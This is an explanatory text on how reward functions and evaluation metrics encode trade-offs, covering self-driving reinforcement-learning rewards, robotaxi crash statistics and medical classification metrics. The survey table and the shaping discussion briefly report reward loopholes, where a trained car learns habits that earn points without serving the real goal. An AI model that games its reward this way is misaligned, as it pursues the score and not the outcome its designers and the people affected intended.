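It is hard to tell by looking at a weight whether it is large enough. Knox and colleagues use a method from utility theory to turn the weights into something people can judge. They compare three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Let p be the chance of a crash at which driving and staying parked get the same expected score:

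(1 − p) × G(success) + p × G(crash) = G(idle)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(success) − G(idle)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

This is the indifference point. (Knox and colleagues write p for the chance of success, which is 1 minus this number.)

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −1,000. Then p is 100/1,100, or 1 in 11. At that rate, a taxi crashes once for every ten successful trips and scores the same overall as if it had stayed parked. If each trip is 10 km long and the crash comes halfway, that is one crash every 105 km, or every 110 km if it comes at the end. Any taxi that crashes less often than this would score better by driving than by staying parked, even though the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a successful trip.

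People can also use the same equation in reverse to work out the score for a crash. If they want the taxi to stay parked unless it crashes less than once in a million kilometres, about 100,000 successful trips have to balance one crash. Each successful trip scores 100 points, so a crash must score about −10 million.

The formula gives a sensible answer only if the measure ranks a crash below staying parked and staying parked below success. If a crash halfway scores higher than staying parked, driving will score better than staying parked no matter how high the crash rate is.

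### Nineteen published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied this test and seven others to published work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers, including all they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. The papers all describe research systems, which the ten trained largely in simulators. The survey is now historical, but it remains the most thorough examination of how engineers wrote such rewards.

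| Sanity check | Sign of trouble | What the survey found or gave as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Shaping rewards with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | People and the reward rank two trips differently | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | The reward accepts more risk than people would | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
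| Learnable loopholes | A trained system has a bad habit that earns points | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out a result that people care about | Example: nothing for passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same result twice | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjust the reward until the system behaves | All 8 teams that described their process |
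| Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, the discount factor, the end conditions or the length of a time step | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward is faulty, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

The shaping terms added or subtracted points for things like staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking, changing lanes and steering straight. These hints can be wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight separated the hints from the real goal or discussed whether the hints could change the best policy, though the 1999 shaping theorem would have let them do so. The racing-game team did notice that its cars took poor lines through bends because they always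 tried to stay in the middle of the track.

The survey's appendix shows how the crash penalties could be so small. In the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car earned 1 point for each metre of progress and lost at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. A crash therefore lost it little beyond the points it could have earned on the rest of the trip, and a car that crashed halfway still scored far higher than one that never moved. A reward function from 2019 deducted 10 points for a collision and gave half a point for overtaking, so 20 overtakings offset one crash. Another, from 2020, deducted 50 points for either a collision or running out of time.

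Only two of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation ranked the three trips correctly. One of these, a 2018 reward for crossing a junction, gave 1 point for getting across and −10 for a collision, and subtracted 0.01 for each fifth of a second. If a crossing takes five seconds and a car that never moves waits until the time limit of 20 seconds, the formula gives p = 0.16, or about one crash in six attempts. For junctions where something blocked the view, the time limit was 60 seconds. Waiting then loses 3 points instead of 1, and p rises to 0.34. Because of the penalty for delay, a car can crash more often at the junctions where it sees less and still score as well as a car that never moves.

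Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into kilometres per crash and compared it with estimates for American drivers. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk driver of 16 or 17 would be rated acceptable. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to assume a route length where a paper gave none, and the racing game should not be held to the standards of a real road. But no reasonable change to the assumptions would close a gap that large.

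Small crash penalties have a practical purpose. A car that has just started learning crashes constantly, and if each crash loses it millions of points, the best thing it can do is never move. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares a new training method with several older rewards, reports this problem. Rewards made up only of penalties led to cars that hardly moved, and one with large safety penalties led to comfortable but overcautious driving. Knox and colleagues argue that this is a problem with learning, and that engineers should not solve it by changing the goal. Engineers can instead start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Most of the eight papers with shaping also judged the finished cars by separate metrics, not by the reward. That limits the harm, but readers cannot tell whether a car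 crashed because it had learned badly or because it had learned exactly what the reward encouraged.

### Whether practice has improved

Later reviews describe much the same habits. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most papers added the terms together, while others used weights that engineers tuned by hand. Nine papers left out comfort altogether. None of the rewards adapted to the driving context, such as weather or the type of road, and the reviewers could find no method for validating a reward other than the eight sanity checks. Their sample includes several papers from the earlier survey, so it is only partly new evidence.

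*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) quotes Russell and Norvig's advice but says that shaping still works well enough for engineers to keep using it. It warns that rewarding a car for both safety and staying near the centre of the lane can make it follow a slow vehicle indefinitely. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that researchers typically merge several objectives into one number, which hides the trade-offs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that by July 2026 hand-weighted rewards were in use alongside reward models learned from data. Fixed rules are easy to interpret but often miss whether a lane change is natural or a car gives way at the right moment. A learned model may do better at this, but its weights are harder to inspect. One system in that survey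 learned its reward from the scores of an existing driving metric, so it would inherit whatever trade-offs between aims the metric contains.

Some researchers have tried to do without weights. A lexicographic order, for example, ranks options by the most important aim and uses the next aim only to break ties. Applied strictly, this would keep the taxi in its garage, because every trip carries a slightly higher risk of a crash than staying parked, and no gain in speed or profit could make up for that risk. The system that Abouelazm and colleagues describe avoids this by giving each aim a threshold, so that once the car is safe enough, the next aim counts. But someone has to choose the threshold, and deciding what counts as safe enough raises the same question as choosing the weight on a crash.

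A rulebook is a more flexible version. It ranks a set of rules by priority, and a planner looks for the action that breaks the fewest important rules. For example, the taxi might cross a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about lines. Abouelazm and colleagues report successful uses in planning software, even with only a few critical rules. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning by ordering the objectives instead of summing them. These methods suit cases where people agree on which aim comes first, but they help less with trade-offs such as speed against comfort, where people will give up a little of either for enough of the other.

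### Adding up over time and over chance

A single number also has to combine what happens at different moments. Russell and Norvig's steady cleaner can get the same total as their energetic one that takes long breaks. Suppose that over ten steps the steady cleaner always keeps one of two squares clean, while the other keeps both clean for five steps and neither for the other five. At one point per clean square in each step, both score 10. If the second clean square in a step is worth only half a point, the steady cleaner still scores 10 but the uneven one scores 7.5. If the second square is worth 2 points, the uneven cleaner scores 15 and the steady one still scores 10. A designer who cares about the difference can therefore express it in the points. Just counting clean squares treats the two patterns as equally good, perhaps without the designer noticing.

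The effect of discounting on later rewards depends on the length of a time step. Most of the ten driving papers used a discount factor of 0.99, often with steps of a tenth of a second. At that rate, a reward loses half its value in about seven seconds, and a reward for reaching a destination one minute away keeps only 0.2% of its value. With the two-second steps used in one paper, the same factor takes more than two minutes to halve a reward's value. This is one reason designers need to state the step length for the eighth sanity check. Engineers mostly use discounting to make learning easier, and Knox and colleagues left it out when they calculated the value of a trip. But if a designer treats the discounted total as the real measure, a taxi with steps of a tenth of a second gains almost nothing by avoiding a traffic jam one minute ahead.

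Chance also matters. Taxi A always takes 20 minutes. Taxi B takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten and 110 minutes the tenth time. Both average 20 minutes, so a penalty of one point per minute ranks them equally, though somebody with a plane to catch would choose A. The designer can reflect this preference by penalizing long delays more heavily. If the penalty rises to 3 points for each minute after the thirtieth, A still loses 20 points a trip, while B loses an average of 36.

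Judging each taxi instead by its worst possible trip would also keep it parked, because the worst possible trip in any moving car is a fatal crash. A compromise is to average over only the worst trips, say the worst 5%. On this measure, taxi A scores 20 minutes and taxi B scores 110. The designer then has to justify choosing 5%.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. Whether this is true depends partly on what can determine the reward. In the standard set-up, the reward at each step is determined only by the current state, the action and the next state.

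David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some wishes cannot be expressed in this form. They found such cases for each of the three kinds of wish they considered, which were a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of courses of events. For example, suppose a taxi passes two junctions on every trip and can keep left or right at each. The company doesn't mind which it does but wants it to do the same at both, so that other drivers can predict it. If "left at both" and "right at both" each earn the highest possible total, then left and right must earn the same at the first junction, and also at the second. But then "left, then right" also earns the highest total, even though the company doesn't want it.

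The obvious fix is to give the taxi a memory. If the state at the second junction includes what the taxi did at the first, the designer can reward a match. To charge more for minutes after the thirtieth, the designer must also include the elapsed time in the state. Adding this kind of information removes many apparent counterexamples to the hypothesis, but it increases the number of states and makes learning harder.

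Michael Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a summed reward can express. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are standard in utility theory: the person can compare any two options, the comparisons don't form a cycle, mixing both options with the same third possibility doesn't reverse the choice, and no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. The fifth is that putting the same first step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that may depend on the step but not on the futures. This factor acts as the discount.

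The fourth condition rules out giving safety absolute priority. If a person would refuse even a tiny increase in the risk of a death, no matter how much time it saved, no finite weight on safety could represent their preferences. Most people do accept small risks to save time, for example by taking taxis.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, found that an ordinary summed reward cannot express most of the ways of combining aims that they examined. Suppose a company scores its taxi from 0 to 10 on speed and on comfort and judges it by whichever average is lower. One policy scores 10 and 0, and another scores 0 and 10, so each gets a mark of 0. Tossing a coin before each trip to choose between them gives averages of 5 and 5, and a mark of 5. No summed reward can rank the coin toss above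 both policies, because the expected total for the coin toss is always halfway between their totals.

Their results on risk are similar. A reward that depends only on the current step cannot in general express a dislike of uncertain totals. The third group, modal tasks, concerns what could happen as well as what does. A company might want its taxi to always be somewhere it could pull over safely, even on trips when it never needs to. Whether a stretch of road meets that condition depends on the surroundings, so one fixed reward can't express the rule for every road.

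These theorems show designers that using a weighted sum is a substantive choice, and that some reasonable aims need memory, thresholds or separate limits. They don't help with choosing the weights. None of the nine driving rewards failed because of a limit on what rewards can express, since a large enough penalty for a crash would have been easy to write down.

### How people judge robotaxis now

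The companies and regulators responsible for real driverless taxis don't rely on one overall score. The most prominent public figures are crash rates. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. The table gives the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
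|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculates the human figures from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for the 32% that drivers never report to the police. Without that allowance, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, uses this approach for Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles.

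A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company's fleet is in the position of a single driver, so the fair comparison counts vehicles in crashes. For the United States as a whole in 2022, that rate was 3.3 per million miles, while the rate of crashes was 1.9. Using the lower figure would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

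*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though that rate was based on two crashes.

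The two studies give very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's figure is weighted towards the busier streets its cars use. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers in both comparisons, but the size of the difference depends on the benchmark.

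These figures can be used to check the example in which a successful trip scores 100 points. The human rate of 4.06 is about one crash every 400,000 km, and Waymo's 1.28 is about one every 1.26 million km. For parking to score higher than driving that causes crashes more often than the average person does, a crash would have to score about −4 million. A score of −10 million corresponds to one crash per million kilometres, which is close to what Waymo's cars already achieve.

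Teoh and colleagues point out that a car with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in their crash sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo does not give a separate rate for deaths because its cars have not driven enough miles. At the human rate in the institute's data, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so one more or one fewer would change the result considerably.

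Crash rates also cover only one of the taxi's five aims. Knox and colleagues made this criticism of regulators' distance-based metrics, which combine miles travelled with a count of one kind of bad event. California, for example, collects miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automation switches off or its safety driver takes over. If a cautious safety driver takes over often, miles per disengagement fall while miles per collision rise.

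A crash rate would not count a car that illegally passes a school bus without a collision, or a taxi that holds up a fire engine without touching it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall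 query*.

Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. In a weighted sum, that reduction would outweigh the 25 times its cars passed a stopped school bus, at almost any weights people might choose. NHTSA instead treats passing a stopped bus as a defect that the company has to fix, however few crashes the cars have elsewhere.

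## How should a measure weigh different kinds of error?

The weight given to each kind of error matters even when a system has only one aim. A program that screens for a disease can miss a sick patient (a false negative) or flag a healthy one (a false positive). Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, although their consequences are rarely equal.

*Practical methodology* gives the extreme example of a disease that affects one person in a million. A program that always answers "healthy" is right 99.9999% of the time without examining anyone. The textbook suggests reporting precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of the program's "ill" answers that are correct, and recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of ill people it finds. Always answering "healthy" gives a recall of zero, while always answering "ill" gives perfect recall but a precision of 0.0001%.

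Goodfellow and colleagues credit the first program with perfect precision because it never raises a false alarm, although strictly the precision formula divides zero by zero here. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) tried such a case in a popular software library and got 0, 1 or no number, depending on one setting.

Precision also depends on how common the disease is. Baygin and colleagues consider a test that finds 80% of ill people and clears 90% of healthy people. If half of those tested are ill, its precision is 89%. If one in 1,000 is ill, testing 10,000 people finds eight of the ten who are ill and raises 999 false alarms. The same test then has a precision of 0.8%, and a doctor would soon stop believing it.

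People who want a single number often use the F-score, which combines precision p and recall r:

F = 2pr / (p + r)

The F-score combines precision and recall, and is low whenever either of them is low. For a test that screens patients for a disease, it equals twice the number of sick patients found, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm the same way, so the F-score doesn't show which is worse.

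### The price of a missed case

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 50 of them are ill. System A finds 40 of the 50 and raises 150 false alarms. System B finds only 25 but raises just 20 false alarms.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 150 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 95.5% |
| Precision | 21% | 56% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| F-score | 0.33 | 0.53 |
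| Cost if a missed case counts as 20 false alarms | 350 | 520 |

System B has higher accuracy, precision and F-score, but it misses half of the ill patients. Its accuracy is barely above the 95% that a program would get by calling everyone healthy. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, A is clearly better, because its errors are equivalent to 350 false alarms (10 × 20 + 150) and B's to 520 (25 × 20 + 20).

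The designer doesn't need to know the exact ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm. System A finds 15 more patients than B but raises 130 more false alarms, or about 8.7 for each extra patient, so A is better if the ratio is above that and B is better if it is below. Neither system is worth using if the ratio is below 0.8, when telling everyone they are healthy would do the least harm, or above 80, when treating everyone as ill would.

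How much weight a measure should give false alarms relative to missed cases depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a blood test but can do serious harm if it leads to surgery, so the same program may need a different measure in each case.

### Where to set the threshold

A and B need not be different programs. Many systems give each case a probability and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold could turn B into A. To find the best threshold, let C_FN be the cost of a missed case and C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and suppose correct answers cost nothing. For a patient who is ill with probability p, raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

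p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag any case whose probability is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The common default threshold of 50% is right only when both mistakes are equally bad.

For a spam filter, the formula moves the threshold in the other direction. If blocking a genuine message is 50 times worse than letting junk through, the filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam is above 50/51, or about 98%. It should then deliver a message with a 51% probability of being spam and block one with a 99% probability.

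The same formula can also show how much worse a person considers one error than another. People may find it hard to say how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer, but easier to say at what risk they would want a biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

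Baygin and colleagues compared several ways of setting a threshold on artificial data in which 10% of the cases were positive and a miss cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. They chose each threshold on one set of 2,000 cases and then tested it on another:

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Threshold | Recall | Precision | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 82% | 60% | 414 |
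| Highest F-score | 0.57 | 78% | 70% | 473.5 |
| Lowest cost | 0.35 | 92% | 44% | 279.5 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 0.28 | 95% | 35% | 274 |

The threshold with the highest F-score produced the highest cost. The recall rule narrowly beat the lowest-cost rule on the new cases, because the best threshold for one sample may not be the best for another.

The formula gives a threshold of 0.048, but the lowest-cost threshold here was 0.35. The formula works only if the scores are real probabilities, and these scores were far too high. The published rates imply that about 69 test cases scored between 0.35 and 0.42, and only six of them (9%) were positive. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often cases turn out positive. For example, about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% should be positive. If a system isn't calibrated, engineers have to correct its scores before using the formula,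 or find the threshold by testing different values on past cases.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to judge medical prediction models by the decisions they lead to. They wanted something that took account of the consequences for patients but needed no data beyond the set on which the model was tested. Their measure, net benefit, subtracts a weighted count of false alarms from the number of patients correctly treated:

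Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / n

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. When t is 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary treatment.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies net benefit to ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and that surgeons can use to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, a threshold of 10% selected 414 women with a malignant tumour and 164 without one for advanced surgery. At this threshold, each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive, so the net benefit is (414 − 164/9)/894 = 0.44.

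Whether a net benefit of 0.44 is good depends on what surgeons would do without the model. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that, the model spares 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but misses 20 cancers, which count as nine unnecessary operations each, or 180 in total. The net gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations without missing any cancers. This is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the rise in accuracy suggests, from 49% with advanced surgery for everyone to 79% with the model.

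The clinicians whom the ADNEX researchers consulted gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%, so some would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one and others only 1.5. A decision curve accommodates this disagreement by plotting net benefit at every threshold in the range. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one throughout that range, so the clinicians could agree to use the model without agreeing on how many unnecessary operations to accept. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference" to make such a chart easier to read.

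A decision curve cannot always produce agreement. If doctors differed as widely about the disease in the example with 1,000 patients, some of their ratios would be above 8.7 and others below it. They would disagree about A and B because they disagree about patients' interests, and no statistic would resolve that disagreement.

### Ranking patients without choosing costs

Researchers often avoid weighing different kinds of error by measuring only how well a system ranks cases. The usual metric is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the share of healthy people who get a false alarm, at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

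AUC depends only on the order of the scores. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change this. At a threshold of 10%, no woman would then get advanced surgery. Ranking and calibration can also favour different models. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models for prostate cancer. One ranked men better, with an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61, but was less well calibrated. A doctor could not choose between them on ranking or calibration alone.

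The statistician David Hand objected in 2009 that AUC contains a hidden assumption about costs. For calibrated models, it can be rewritten as an average cost over many thresholds, weighted toward those where the model's own scores are most common. Two models tested on the same patients are therefore judged by different mixtures of costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) notes that how heavily a missed cancer counts then depends on the model being tested.

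Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting AUC. They argue that it has a clear meaning, that nobody should expect a measure of ranking to account for how bad each kind of error is, and that developers can take a poor ranking as a sign to look for better predictors. But they say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, and they want it reported with calibration and net benefit.

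One practical defence of AUC is that a developer building a system may not know how harmful each kind of error will be, and the harm may differ between hospitals. AUC measures how well a system ranks patients, and some decisions require a ranking, as when a hospital must choose who gets a limited number of intensive-care beds. Flores and colleagues accept AUC here if the number of beds is unknown or changes. They object to it where each decision is separate, as with most diagnoses, because treating one patient does not prevent the doctor from treating the next.

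Recent guides disagree about which metric to use for rare conditions. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when the healthy population is large. Van Calster and colleagues reject that metric for medical decisions because it ignores the healthy people whom the system correctly leaves alone, and because it mixes ranking with usefulness without stating how much each kind of error matters. Baygin and colleagues kept the scores of ill and healthy people the same but reduced the share of ill people from 50% to 1%. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.87, while average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.88 to 0.35. The drop shows that false alarms have become a problem, but the designer still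 has to decide how many are acceptable.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

If people disagree about how bad each kind of error is, a system can give them a probability and let each of them apply their own threshold. The measure should then reward honest and accurate probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if a system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability.

The Brier score is an example. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose a patient's true chance of being ill is 30%:

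| Reported probability | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means the system scores best, on average, by reporting the probability it believes. Absolute error is not proper, and the system does better under it by reporting no risk at all. Log loss, which engineers also use to train a spam filter, is another proper rule. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does, and a system that gives a 0% probability to something that then happens has an infinite loss.

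Accuracy at a fixed threshold is also improper in most medical uses. The group of 894 women had 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, every strictly proper measure improved. But most of the improper measures of classification got noticeably worse, and a team that judged its work by accuracy would have rejected the correction.

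The Brier score is also twice an average penalty. Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of c and a miss has a penalty of 1 − c, so that the best threshold is c. A healthy patient with a reported probability of s gets a false alarm at every threshold below s, and adding up the penalties from 0 to s gives s²/2. An ill patient is missed at every threshold above s, and adding up the penalties from s to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2. Each total is half the squared error. The Brier score therefore gives equal weight to every value of c from 0 to 1, while log loss gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1.

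Critics of the Brier score objected in 2017 that this average includes thresholds no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over a plausible range. Their example is tamoxifen, which doctors give to women at high risk of breast cancer. Guidelines have set the threshold at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, which by the cost formula makes a missed case as bad as 59, 49 or 32 unnecessary treatments. Flores and colleagues trained one model specifically for a 2% threshold. Its ordinary Brier score was much worse than the standard version's (0.0415 against 0.0263), but between 1.66% and 3% it scored better than all the other models they tested (0.00055 against 0.00066). This is one dataset, but it shows that choosing by the ordinary score can mean rejecting the model that is best for the actual decision.

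Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a metric by answering two questions:

| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Costs known | Net benefit, or accuracy if both errors are equally bad | Precision or recall among those chosen |
| Costs uncertain | Brier score or log loss, over the plausible range | AUC |

Some researchers think that, in practice, people most often make each decision separately and are uncertain how much harm each kind of error would do. But when these researchers used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, they found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of the conferences and AUC at the third, which specialises in health. Fewer than 15% of the papers used proper scoring rules.

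### Large errors, small errors and partial credit

For a system that predicts quantities, errors differ in size as well as in kind. The choice in *Machine Learning Basics* between many medium-sized mistakes and a rare large one depends on how harm grows with the size of an error. Suppose one system is wrong by 3, 3, 3 and 3 on four predictions, and another by 0, 0, 0 and 9:

| Errors | Mean error | Mean squared error | Errors above 5 | Errors above 1 |
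|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 9 | 2.25 | 20.25 | 1 | 1 |

The mean error suits cases where harm is proportional to the size of the error, such as an incorrect bill. The mean squared error suits cases where an error of 9 does more than three times the harm of an error of 3. In other cases, an error matters only if it exceeds a tolerance. If a part fits as long as it is within 5 millimetres, only the second system has a failure, but if the tolerance is 1 millimetre, the first system fails every time.

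The choice of error measure also changes what a system learns to predict. Suppose four parcels are late by 0, 0, 0 and 9 hours, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. If the system must predict the same delay for all four, predicting the median, 0 hours, gives the lowest mean absolute error, while predicting the average, 2.25 hours, gives the lowest mean squared error. If a company judged its system by mean absolute error, the best-scoring system would tell every customer to expect no delay.

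Partial credit in transcription raises the same question. Suppose two systems each read four four-digit house numbers. The first gets one digit wrong in every number. The second reads three numbers perfectly and gets every digit wrong in the fourth. Both get 75% of the digits right, but the first has no correct house numbers and the second has three. The second system is far better for making a map, but the two create about the same amount of work for a clerk who checks each number and retypes the wrong digits.

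Some wrong addresses on a map are worse than others. Reading 1248 as 1246 may send a visitor next door, while reading it as 7248 may send them across town. A count of wrong digits would score these two errors the same, but a measure based on the distance between the marked house and the real one would reflect the difference.

### Letting the system decline to answer

The Street View system that read house numbers could leave hard photographs to a person. Coverage is the share of cases a system answers itself. Developers can raise accuracy by lowering coverage, but a system that declines every case is useless even though it makes no mistakes, so the project set targets for both accuracy and coverage. At 98% accuracy and 95% coverage, a system given 100,000 photographs would answer 95,000, get about 1,900 of those wrong, and leave 5,000 for people to read.

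*Practical methodology* advises leaving a photograph to a person when the system is less likely than a person to read the address in it correctly. That rule leaves out the cost of the person's time. Suppose a wrong address costs $2, a person charges $0.05 to read a photograph, and people are wrong 2% of the time. Giving a photograph to a person then costs $0.09 on average, $0.05 for the reading and $0.04 for mistakes. Answering automatically costs an average of $2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the system is right, so the system should answer when p is above 95.5%. The rule would set the threshold at 98%, so photographs with p between 95.5% and 98% would go to people even though answering automatically would cost less.

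A medical system that can ask for a second opinion needs two risk thresholds instead of one. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a second opinion, which is always right. The system then has the lowest expected penalty if it dismisses patients whose risk is below 2.5%, raises the alarm for those above 50% and asks for a second opinion on the rest. Without that option, it would have to raise the alarm for everyone above 4.8%.

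A metric that counts "uncertain" as just another wrong answer does not reward a system for using that label. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) discusses this problem for language models that choose which studies to include in a research review. If a study belongs in the review, marking it "uncertain" is a milder mistake than excluding it, because a person can still look at it. The paper recommends giving each combination of true and predicted category its own penalty, and users are expected to revise the metric before using more computing power to optimise the prompt.

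### A factory's requirements as the metric

In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) used data from circuit-board production to test how much the choice of measure matters. Cameras inspect the soldering and send suspected faults to a human inspector, but about 99% of these alarms are false. A model could help the factory by dismissing false alarms before they reach the inspector, but any real defect it dismisses, called a slip, causes trouble later in production. The researchers' targets were to remove at least 40% of the false alarms and let through at most 1% of the real defects.

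A program that dismissed every alarm would let through every defect, yet its accuracy was 99.2%, higher than that of all but one of the models trained with standard metrics. The F-score made this failure easier to detect, but Pfab and Rothering calculate that a model could have an F-score of 0.995 and still miss the targets. They therefore defined metrics based on the targets. One metric scores a model by the share of false alarms it removes, provided its slip rate is below 1%. Otherwise, the score is a negative number that reflects how far the slip rate exceeds the limit.

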